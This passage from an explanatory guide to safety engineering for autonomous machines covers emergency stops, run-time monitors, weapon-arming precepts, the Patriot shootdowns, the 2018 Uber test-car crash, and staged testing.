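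The manufacturer instructed users to set the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The investigators recommended that employers write this into their procedures, train workers in it and check that they comply. Those are the weakest kinds of remedy, and a design change would have been better. If the forklift had stayed still until somebody pressed a restart button located well away from the forks, the worker would probably have survived even if he had forgotten the rule. The mine-clearing vehicle that restarts when its radio reconnects has the same design fault.

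Warnings come last because they depend on people noticing them, understanding them and doing the right thing. The forklift's alarm worked, but it drew the man towards the machine. Painted lines, horns and flashing lights also lose their effect when they are constant, so a horn that sounds only in the ten seconds before a flail starts is more useful than a light that flashes all day.

### A stop that does not depend on the main software

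An emergency stop has to work when the main computer has crashed or is giving the wrong commands. On a fixed robot, pressing the button usually opens a separate circuit, which cuts power to the motors and lets the brakes close. Some machines use a separate safety controller instead. A touch-screen button that sends a stop command to the main program is useful for ordinary work but is not an emergency stop, because it fails when the program does.

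A mobile machine needs a radio stop, and the safest kind stops the machine whenever the operator's signal stops arriving. The operator's transmitter sends a "keep running" message several times a second. If the receiver gets none for, say, half a second, it cuts the power through its own circuit. A flat battery, a broken aerial or a hill in the way will then stop the machine. A receiver that relied on a "stop" message would miss it in these cases.

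With this arrangement, brief interference causes unnecessary stops, an enemy can halt the machine by jamming its radio signal, and a mine-clearing vehicle may stop where nobody can safely walk. Operators who get tired of false stops may lengthen the time limit or bypass the receiver. Improving the radio costs more but keeps the protection.

Several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover how reliable a stop should be. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a machine's controls from *a*, the lowest level, to *e*. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the protection unable to work. The last column applies three of these ranges to the mine-clearing vehicle, assuming it runs eight hours a day, 200 days a year, for five years (8,000 hours).

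| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected over the vehicle's life |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 to 3 in a million | 0.008 to 0.024 |
| *d* | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.0008 to 0.008 |
| *e* | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.00008 to 0.0008 |

ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops on all machinery, sets level *c* as the minimum. For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level *d* the usual requirement. The 2025 edition is more explicit about what each safety function must achieve, so a buyer should ask which level applies to the emergency stop on that class of robot and ask to see the certificate for it. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) doesn't cover robots made before it was published, or uses where the public has access. A firm therefore can't assume that a used robot meets the current rules.

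A machine can meet its performance level and still injure someone. Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises a robot arm that works without a fence at up to 10 metres a second, with all its safety features certified to level *d*. The claim comes from a press release, although an outside testing company issued the certificate. Level *d* means that the safety parts should seldom fail. It doesn't mean that the arm will detect every hand in every position, and it doesn't cover the danger from a knife in the gripper that is sharp enough to injure someone at low speed.

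A small team that builds its own stop from hobby components can't claim any safety level for it, because it has no failure data for those components. It can buy a certified safety relay and radio stop, and test them every morning by stopping the machine at low speed with nobody near. It should also switch off the transmitter while the machine is moving, since pressing the stop button doesn't test whether the machine stops when it loses the radio signal.

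Even a perfect emergency stop has two limits. Somebody or something has to trigger it in time, which was impossible at Lohatla, where the gun fired for less than a second. Stopping the machine also doesn't free a person it is already crushing. In the 1984 accident, the robot stalled against the operator but kept pressing on his chest. Nobody found him until a colleague became curious about the air hose, which had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes. Rescuers tried several times to move the robot with its hand-held controller, and succeeded only after fetching a second one from another robot. The Grainger College of Engineering recommends that, where possible, people be able to move a robot's joints by hand without power. Crews should practise this, because there may not be time to find the manual when someone is trapped.

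### Machines that fall when they lose power

Some stops cut power immediately, while others bring the machine to rest under control and then cut power. Most fixed robots can use either kind, but a walking robot generally needs a controlled stop because it balances by constantly adjusting its joints and falls over without power.

A legged robot can be more dangerous when it falls than when it walks. A 70-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres a second has about 9 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 600 joules.

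In a controlled stop, the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off. This avoids the fall, but for those few seconds the emergency stop depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. A separate, simpler controller that only lowers the robot would help, and so would joints that resist movement when they lose power, so that the robot sinks instead of toppling. Neither works if the robot has already tripped. The most dependable protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls with its arms stretched out. During tests, a team can also hang the robot from an overhead frame, which costs little and makes it safe to cut the power at any moment.

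No international standard yet covers factory robots that must actively balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

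By June 2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft of a safety standard for humanoid robots for comment, an early stage with further votes to come. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, is aiming for publication in about May 2028. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a similar three-year timetable in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), and says the group wants to define safe outcomes and leave the technical method to manufacturers.

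The standard will leave out many operators who most need help. It excludes aircraft, robots that a person steers throughout, and robots used outside workplaces that restrict public access. ISO lists military robots among its examples of non-industrial use. Makers of wheeled factory robots already have more guidance because the American standard R15.08 covers their machines. ANSI describes a new part of that standard, from 2026, on what users must do to operate these robots safely.

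China is moving faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, with a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. Moving at that speed gives people more time to get out of the way and makes a collision gentler, but it barely affects the energy of a fall. Most of the requirements the newspaper describes concern performance, such as grasping a rigid object successfully at least 90 per cent of the time. Mandatory safety rules are at an earlier stage. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) reported for Xinhua that the industry ministry would take comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards, including mechanical and electrical safety.

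Research is further along than the rules. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including ways to cope with falls and broken parts, while fewer dealt with standards.

Cutting an aircraft's power is a last resort. A rotor drone keeps some of its forward speed as it falls. Without air resistance, a drone travelling at 15 metres a second would fall from 100 metres in about 4.5 seconds and land about 68 metres ahead. Air resistance usually shortens that distance, and a following wind can lengthen it. The crew needs an empty area at least that long under the flight path before it can treat a power cut as safe.

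When a drone loses its radio signal, it should follow a response its crew chose beforehand for that part of the flight. It might hover for a few seconds, land at a place the crew has cleared, or fly back by a route that avoids people. If the drone is about to leave the area kept clear of people, cutting the motors makes sense, since a crash inside that area is better than a flight over a town. An armed drone that automatically returns to its crew can endanger them, so it should land away from them.

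### How far away is far enough

A protection that takes time to work also needs distance. The mine-clearing vehicle flails at a slow walking pace, but suppose that its top speed is 2 metres a second and that a fault could send it forward at that speed with the flail spinning. The stop signal takes 0.5 seconds to act, and the vehicle then brakes at 1 metre per second squared:

vehicle's travel = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 3 metres

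The vehicle has stopped after 2.5 seconds, but the flail is heavy and needs 6 seconds from the moment the signal acts. Somebody who hasn't noticed the danger may walk towards it for the whole 6.5 seconds. Machine-safety standards commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second:

person's travel = 1.6 × (0.5 + 6) = 10.4 metres

The stop must therefore begin while the person is at least 3 + 10.4 = 13.4 metres from the flail. Anyone closer could reach the chains while they are still turning.

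| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4 m |
| The team limits the vehicle to 1 m/s | 11.4 m |
| The team fits a brake that stops the flail in 3 seconds | 8.6 m |
| Mud halves the vehicle's braking | 15.4 m |
| An operator needs 2 seconds to notice the person and press the button | 20.6 m |
| The person runs at 4 m/s | 29 m |

The flail brake helps more than twice as much as the lower speed limit. The calculation also gives the range a person-detecting sensor needs. If dust limits the sensor to 10 metres, it can't protect a walking person even when the vehicle is parked, because the flail alone requires 10.4 metres. The team would have to fit the brake or stop work when the dust gets too thick.

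None of these distances allows for thrown debris, so nobody should stand 14 metres away to watch. A stone leaving the chains at 30 metres a second could travel about 90 metres without air resistance, and fragments from an exploding mine may go much farther. The exclusion distance must be the larger of the stopping distance and the debris distance. For debris, the team should use the manufacturer's figure or the rules of the local mine-clearance authority. The 13.4 metres applies only if somebody breaks the rule and walks in, and the stop must have begun by the time they are that close.

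The team should measure the inputs to the calculation on its own vehicle. It can film the flail after a stop command to time how long the flail takes to stop, then repeat the test on a slope, on wet ground and with a weak battery. The calculation should use the worst result, because some stops will take longer than the average.

### Arming a weapon

A weapon's energy endangers everyone nearby until the weapon has left, so the crew should keep the weapon unable to go off for as long as possible. This is the purpose of the Department of Defense precept on loading and energising weapons late. The precept also puts fewer people at risk, because most of those who transport, store and prepare a weapon never have to be near it when it is live. It works only if the crew has somewhere safe to be when the weapon becomes live.

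Arming should also require at least two independent conditions. Two conditions that rely on the same program or battery should count as one. At least one condition should occur only after the weapon has left its crew, so that no mistake on the ground can satisfy them all. The software that selects targets should never be able to arm and fire a weapon alone, even if it has its own separate limits and its developers believe it is reliable.

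No single fault, whether a broken part, a wrong command or a crew member's mistake, should be able to fire the weapon. A fuze is the part of a munition that controls when it can explode. The American fuze-safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the fuze's safety system fails and lets the fuze arm or function before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence.

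A failure rate of one in a million is a reasonable requirement even for cheap drones when there are many of them. If each of the roughly 340,000 drones that the Pentagon planned to help produce carried one munition, that rate would mean 0.34 expected failures. A rate of one in 10,000, which might look respectable to a workshop that has never had an accident, would mean 34, many of which could happen beside the crew.

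A front-line workshop has no practical way to show that a fuze it makes meets the one-in-a-million standard. It is far safer to use munitions whose fuzes have passed an official review and to leave their safety devices unaltered. If a drone can't carry a munition without altering or bypassing those devices, the unit should ask an explosives specialist for a different one.

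## Limiting and supervising what the machine decides

Before a machine carries out a plan, a simple program or a person can review the plan and block it. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for this. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test a checkpoint thoroughly even when they can't thoroughly test the software that makes the plans. The guide also counts an operator's approval as a checkpoint, but the term fits people less well because a tired operator may approve a plan that a rested one would refuse.

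In the guide's scheme, the checkpoint gives a task to the planning software, compares the resulting plan with fixed limits, and authorises or blocks the plan. The limits can cover how long the machine may act, where it may go and how it may move. If a person has to approve the plan, the checkpoint sends them both the plan and the result of the comparison.

For the mine-clearing vehicle, the checkpoint might need to confirm only that the path stays inside the fence line, the speed is below the limit, the technician's switch is in the working position, and the operator's permission has not expired. Each check takes a few lines of code, while the planning software may have many thousands.

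### A simple program that can overrule a complicated one

A run-time monitor repeats such comparisons many times a second while the machine works. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 proposal by Seto and colleagues, which Lui Sha later summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". F3269 is an ASTM International standard for aircraft, but its design suits ground vehicles just as well.

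| Part | Job | On the mine-clearing vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, using software that nobody can fully check | Plans the route and sets the speed |
| Input manager | Checks the sensor data | Compares the satellite position with the distance the tracks have covered |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the machine is about to break a limit | Calculates whether the vehicle can still stop before the fence line |
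| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time | Connects the motors to the planner or the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the machine safe | Brakes the tracks and stops the flail |

Every part except the complex function needs evidence as strong as that function's job would normally demand. This still saves work, because the simple parts are much easier to check. The complex function can then be an ordinary commercial product, and its developers can change it without repeating most of the approval. A unit that retrains its drones' software every night, as Hegseth wanted, could at least keep the monitor unchanged, though the monitor would protect people only from the dangers it checks for.

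The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) costs $104. A small team can run the monitor on a second, inexpensive computer with its own battery. In an example from the Department of Defense, a ground vehicle uses one processor to navigate and another to check whether it is about to roll over.

A monitor is useful only if it can detect the problem and the backup can deal with it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must show both for every condition in which the complex function will operate, and rule out its use in any condition where they can't. For instance, if the mine-clearing vehicle's brakes hold only on slopes of up to 15 degrees, the team has to keep it off steeper ground.

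The monitor also has to act before the machine reaches the limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions, separates the hard limit from the earlier threshold at which the monitor takes over. The gap between them has to cover the time the sensors, monitor, backup and machine take to respond. If the threshold is too cautious, the monitor will interrupt safe work, and people will stop trusting it. The first edition also treated repeated takeovers on one mission as a sign that the complex function might not be working properly. A team should therefore record every takeover and find its cause, even when the backup worked.

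Engineers at NASA have favoured several simple monitors over a single "mother of all" monitor that checks every danger, partly because simple ones are easier to test. The team then needs to set rules in advance for when the monitors' outputs conflict. If one monitor triggers a swerve to avoid a person and another blocks crossing the fence line, the obvious rule is to brake.

### Keeping the vehicle behind a line

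The simplest fence monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A smoother method, called a control barrier function, lowers the permitted speed as the machine gets closer to the limit. It uses one condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here *h* is the safety margin, which is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. Its rate of change, *dh/dt*, is negative when the machine is approaching the limit. The team chooses α (alpha), a positive number that sets what share of the remaining margin the machine may use up per second. The permitted rate of approach shrinks with the margin, and if the margin starts positive and the machine obeys the condition, the margin can never become negative.

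Suppose the vehicle is driving straight towards the fence line, a boundary stored in its map. At its top speed of 2 metres a second, it could cover 1 metre in the 0.5 seconds before a command acts. The team therefore defines *h* as the distance to the line minus 1 metre. Because the margin shrinks at the vehicle's own speed, the condition becomes:

speed ≤ α × (distance to the line − 1)

With α at 0.5 per second, the limits are:

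| Distance to the line | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m or more | 2 m/s (the vehicle's top speed) |
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

If the planner commands more than the permitted speed, the monitor substitutes the permitted one. The monitor needs no information about how the planner works or why it commanded a higher speed. The limit applies only to movement towards the fence, so the vehicle can drive along it at full speed.

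The brakes limit the choice of α. To follow the table from 2 metres a second, the vehicle must slow at 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second squared, the most its brakes can manage. With α at 1, the monitor would allow full speed until 3 metres from the line and then require twice the braking the vehicle has. In mud that halves the braking, α must be no more than 0.25, and the vehicle must start slowing 9 metres from the line. The team should therefore choose α from its worst braking test.

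### What a monitor misses

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides on using the first edition of F3269 for learned software, states that the aim is to "guarantee that there are no surprises", meaning that the learned software may still do surprising things but these won't affect safety. This guarantee is too strong, because a monitor can fail in at least three ways.

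The monitor may have the wrong position for the vehicle. If the satellite receiver is wrong by 6 metres, the vehicle can be a metre beyond the fence line while the monitor calculates that it is still 5 metres inside. The input manager can catch a sudden error, since a vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres a second can't move 6 metres in one second. A slow drift is harder to catch, especially when the tracks slip in mud and make their count wrong as well. The team can subtract the largest likely error from the margin, or build a bank of earth that stops the vehicle whatever position the receiver reports.

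The monitor may also lack a rule for the danger. The fence monitor would let the vehicle run over a person inside the fence, because it checks only the boundary. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy, 2025) addresses failures that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. The researchers' software learned from camera images to predict the results of an action, and people labelled which results were failures. The software could then block actions that led towards a failure, whether a person or another program was controlling the arm.

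This method learns the limits from examples, so it can miss dangers they did not include. In a second paper from 2025, Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy found that such a filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar, risky situation as safe. To address this, they measured how uncertain the predictions were and steered the arm away from situations where the uncertainty was high. This is promising, but both papers tested robot arms in laboratories. Engineers also cannot check all of a learned monitor, so it loses the main advantage of a run-time monitor. A small team should use a learned monitor only as an extra alarm, alongside simple limits on speed and position.

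Finally, the backup may have no safe option. The Department of Defense describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. It switched to its preset safe state and went round in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off could have stopped it sooner. A drone with a failing battery over a crowd is a worse case, because every action it can still take endangers someone. The only good protection is a rule, set before the flight, that keeps it away from crowds.

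A team that copies a monitor from an older machine can copy a fault with it, even if the monitor worked on that machine. The guide's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its engineers had reused software that worked on the Ariane 4, including a module that had no use after launch. A number in that module grew too large for the space allotted to it, which caused an error. The flight computer treated the resulting error message as data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

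### Learning stays off

Learning during operation can invalidate a machine's approval. If a team validates a person-detector in March and the detector keeps adjusting itself in April, the March test results no longer apply. The Department of Defense advises that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until it has been validated, and that the operator should be able to switch learning off. With learning off, the machine can still collect data and work out new behaviour, but it stores that behaviour for testing instead of acting on it.

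Learning also makes identical machines different. Five vehicles that learn separately for a month become five different designs, so a successful test of one is little evidence about the others.

The guide allows learning to stay on during a mission as an exception, when the likely benefit outweighs the risk. That risk seems hard to estimate, because the behaviour the machine will learn doesn't exist yet when the decision is made. A small team should keep learning off whenever people could come within the machine's reach, and retrain the software in the workshop.

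The team can enforce this with few resources by calculating a digital fingerprint of the approved software file and setting the vehicle to start only if the loaded file matches it. This also prevents the vehicle from starting if a technician loads last month's file by mistake.

The guide also suggests defining the limits within which a learned model is reliable and passing decisions outside them to a person. The model's confidence is a poor limit because a classifier can assign very high confidence to an image of static. Conditions that a separate sensor can measure, such as light level and dust, are safer limits.

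### Which commands to obey

Authentication proves who sent a command, but an authorised operator can still send a dangerous one. The Department of Defense therefore wants the machine to accept commands only from whoever is authorised to control it, and to reject any command that its current mode does not allow. The machine should then report the rejection and fall back on a preset action. For example, the mine-clearing vehicle should reject "start flail" while the technician's switch is off, even if the right operator sends the command with the correct password.

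Late commands are also dangerous. If the radio drops out just as the operator sends "start flail", it could store the message and deliver it 40 seconds later, when the technician has walked up to clear the chains. Each command should have a serial number and an expiry time so that the vehicle ignores anything late or repeated. This also defeats an intruder who records a genuine command and sends it again.

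Each machine needs its own identifier, or an operator with two vehicles may start the wrong one. When one operator hands over to another, the first should keep control until the second confirms receiving all the necessary information. Otherwise each may believe the other is in charge.

A stop command should have looser rules than a start command, because a mistaken start can kill someone and a mistaken stop usually wastes only a few minutes. The guide suggests that on a test range several people may need the power to stop the weapons from firing. Looser rules don't suit an aircraft that would fall if stopped, or combat, where an enemy could exploit an easy stop.

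### When the link fails

A machine that loses its radio link can stop, return or continue, and each of these responses has killed people or could. The mine-clearing vehicle's stop receiver cuts the vehicle's power when the receiver loses its signal, so the vehicle can return or continue only if the ordinary data link fails while the stop receiver still has its signal.

| Response | Where it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
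|---|---|---|
| Stop | On level ground, with nobody who needs to reach the vehicle | It rolls down a slope, or somebody walks among mines to recover it |
| Return | Along a cleared lane that is still empty | It reverses into a technician who has followed it |
| Continue | Inside a fence, for a short fixed time | Nobody can stop it if it starts to do something wrong |

A Department of Defense guide lists the hazard of a ground vehicle losing communications and rolling downhill into people. The remedy is a parking brake that engages when the power goes off. In another of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle returns at reduced speed and has a sensor that detects obstacles behind it. A drone with no preset response to lost communications may fly on until it is out of range.

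The mine-clearing vehicle should stop and stay stopped if anyone might be near it. If it is halfway down a lane and nobody is inside the fence, backing out slowly with the flail off may be better, since people are tempted to walk in when a vehicle is stranded. In either case, the flail should stay off until somebody resets it.

An armed machine needs stricter limits. The guide advises that it should not choose new targets during an unexpected loss of communications. A crew also needs to know beforehand what state a drone's weapon will be in when the link returns, in case the link fails just after they order it to fire. The machine should be able to distinguish radio silence ordered by its crew from a failure, or it will abandon the mission every time they order silence.

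### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre argues that human control of an autonomous machine requires the ability to predict what the machine will do in its surroundings and the ability to correct it when it does something else. American Patriot crews lacked both abilities in 2003.

The Patriot is an air-defence missile system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly was probably not working. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been taught to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its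 classification as the aircraft's path changed.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, studied the shootdowns for the army. He blamed the designers for automating one function after another without working out what job remained for the crew, and the army for training crews in routine drills more than in judging unusual situations. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that a highly automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew becomes in effect fully automatic.

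His analysis is persuasive because the crew that shot down the Tornado did have to approve the shot, but their approval added little protection, since they had hardly any information except the computer's answer. Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine missile attacks. If the computer misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms against nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in three would be a friendly aircraft. A crew that practised only against real missiles would not have learned how often an alarm could be false.

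Better training is expensive, but a small unit can adopt part of the remedy. It can include false alarms in its exercises and give the operator a source of information that doesn't pass through the machine's classifier, such as a radio call to the nearest friendly unit.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

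The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Most of the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, adds detail about the last second and a half.

| Time before impact | What happened |
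|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.5 s | She was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 s | It determined that a collision was imminent |
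| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 s | The car alerted the operator that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour |

The software detected the pedestrian in time. According to *Blind Spot*, it discarded her earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path. A monitor that calculated only whether something was moving into the lane, without classifying it, might have done better.

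The design of the emergency response made things worse. If the software calculated that it couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limits, it relied on the operator instead of braking hard to soften the impact. If the car had begun to brake at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, 0.3 seconds after it detected the coming collision, it would have hit her at about 22 miles an hour, with less than a third of the energy of the actual impact.

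Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, which removed an independent backup that Uber had not fully replaced. When Volvo later simulated the crash with both systems on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had not recognised this risk well enough. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings.

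Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise still used two. Uber's self-driving division had no separate safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture led to the poor supervision, and that Uber lacked staff with a background in safety management. It also criticised Arizona for weak oversight and noted that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, was crossing outside a crosswalk.

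Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This resembles the scapegoating of operators that UNIDIR warned about, although the operator did choose to watch television. Other teams can learn more from the company's part, because Uber could have expected that some operator would eventually look away.

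After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove, and let the Volvo's safety systems work alongside its own. Fortune also reported that Uber said its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. None of the measures involving people needed new technology, and a small team could adopt most of them. For example, it could put phones in a box before each run and watch ten random minutes of video a week.

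### How long a person takes

A team can calculate how much inattention its machine allows. Suppose the mine-clearing vehicle is moving at 2 metres a second towards a person who is standing still. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice and press the stop button, the signal takes 0.5 seconds to act, and the vehicle then needs 2 metres to brake:

distance = speed × (operator's time + signal delay) + braking = 2 × (3 + 0.5) + 2 = 9 metres

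The vehicle needs 9 metres to stop, so it stops one metre short of a person 10 metres ahead. If the operator looks away for one more second, the vehicle needs 11 metres and hits the person. The exclusion distance has to be longer still, because the flail takes more time to stop than the vehicle.

Three seconds is a guess at the operator's reaction time, and probably too short for late in a dull afternoon. The team can measure the reaction time by having a colleague place a dummy in the lane without warning, since an operator who expects a test will react much faster. The team should repeat the test over several days and use the slowest result.

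One operator with several machines can look at only one of them at a time. Suppose the operator watches each screen for 2 seconds before moving to the next. A person may step in front of a vehicle just after the operator has looked away from it, so every extra vehicle adds 2 seconds to the longest delay:

| Vehicles per operator | Longest wait for the operator's attention | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Highest speed that still stops within 10 m |
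|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 9 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 2 | 2 s | 13 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 3 | 4 s | 17 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 5 | 8 s | 25 m | 0.8 m/s |

The five vehicles together are still faster than one at full speed, so this arrangement can make sense if the team lowers the speed. The calculation assumes that nothing else happens. If each vehicle needs the operator's full attention 5 per cent of the time, at random, the chance that at least one of the other four needs help while the operator is dealing with the first is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The chance is higher when the vehicles' problems share a cause, such as a dust storm or radio interference.

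An alarm that directs the operator to the right screen shortens the wait, but only for dangers that the machine detects. The Department of Defense recommends giving operators of many machines few tasks, ranked by importance, and giving each machine its own stop in case it fails to respond to a group command. For machines that can kill, a sensible rule is that one person may supervise several only if each can avoid people without help. Nobody's life then depends on which screen the operator is watching, and the operator can deal with delays and unusual situations.

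### Automation against human error

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people cause most accidents. The NTSB told a US Senate committee that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, that the large majority of these deaths were linked to human error, and that it expected automated vehicles and collision-avoidance technology to reduce them significantly. Scharre, who worries about autonomous weapons more than most, agrees that autopilots have made flying safer.

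The argument is strongest for automation that overrules a person only in an emergency. American F-16 fighters have a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has blacked out, and then returns it. ASTM includes such a system as an example and allows a person to take the place of the complex function, so the monitor can check a human pilot as it would a neural network. The Volvo's automatic braking would have provided this kind of backup for Uber's operator if the company had left it on.

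Crashes caused by human error are a weaker argument for removing the person. Accident records include the crashes that drivers caused but not those they prevented, and American drivers travelled nearly 90 million miles for each death in 2018. A machine that avoids the usual human mistakes may also make new ones, such as losing track of where a pedestrian was a moment ago.

People and software can each cover some of the other's mistakes if the team gives them different jobs. On the mine-clearing vehicle, the software monitor should enforce the fence line and the speed limit, because an operator's attention can lapse. The operator should watch for hazards the software wasn't programmed to handle, such as a child climbing the fence. The speed limit should be low enough that the operator can intervene in time even with the slowest reaction the team has measured.

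## Testing before anyone relies on it

A team can find most faults in a dangerous machine before it can hurt anyone. The team should test in stages, adding energy, room to move and nearby people only when the results justify each addition. Even a long series of successful tests proves less about rare failures than most people expect, so the team also has to arrange each test so that nobody is injured if the machine fails.

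### From simulation to limited use

The team with the mine-clearing vehicle could use five stages. The numbers are invented, as before.

| Stage | What the team must show to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the real control software drives a model of the vehicle | The software keeps to the fence line, speed limit and stop rules in every scenario from the hazard list | It breaks a limit, or the model's stopping distance differs from the real vehicle's by more than 10 per cent |
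| Flail removed: the real vehicle drives with a lamp in the flail's place | Every stop works, and the lamp stays dark through 300 pretend debris clearings | A stop fails, or the lamp lights once |
| Fenced yard: the flail is back on, at low speed, with nobody inside | The monitor stops the vehicle before the fence from every direction | A stop takes longer than the team assumed, or the monitor takes over for no known reason |
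| Empty range: full speed and full flail power, over dummy mines | The flail hits 300 dummies out of 300, and all debris lands inside the exclusion distance | It misses a dummy, or a stone lands outside |
| Limited use: one site, one trained crew, daylight only, for a month | People who check the ground afterwards find no live mines, and nobody has a near miss | Either of these happens, or the software or the ground changes |

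At the third stage, a drone team could tie its drone to the ground or fly it inside a net, and a walking robot could hang from its overhead frame.

Simulation is the only stage of testing that can safely repeat a dangerous event, such as a child climbing the fence, a thousand times. But a simulation contains only what somebody put into it, and a programmer may leave out wet clay or a chain wrapped round the shaft. For this reason, US defence policy requires the intended user or an appropriate agency to accredit any simulation that supports a decision to buy a weapon, according to the Department of Defense guide of 2021. A small team can do something similar by reproducing a dozen real runs in its simulator, including the worst braking test, and comparing the simulated results with the real ones.

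The second stage deserves the most time, because the team can cause failures deliberately. They can unplug a sensor, freeze the main computer or interrupt the radio at the worst moment, then check whether the lamp lights. The tracks can still crush a person, so everyone stays outside the fence. An armed drone at this stage should carry an inert object as heavy as its munition, since a drone that flies well empty may handle badly when loaded.

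Before starting each stage of testing, the team should write down the conditions for moving to the next. Otherwise, people who are behind schedule will find reasons why a failure didn't count. The Department of Defense wants a programme's chief tester to work with safety engineers on measurable criteria, and a team of eight can do this in a meeting. The person who promised the delivery date should not decide whether the vehicle has passed.

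After a failure, the team should return to the earliest stage that could have revealed it. If the flail restarts on the range after a radio dropout, the team takes the vehicle back to the second stage and investigates why 300 pretend clearings didn't light the lamp. Perhaps nobody interrupted the radio during them. The team then adds the missing test to that stage for every later version.

### What clean runs prove

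Suppose the machine has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

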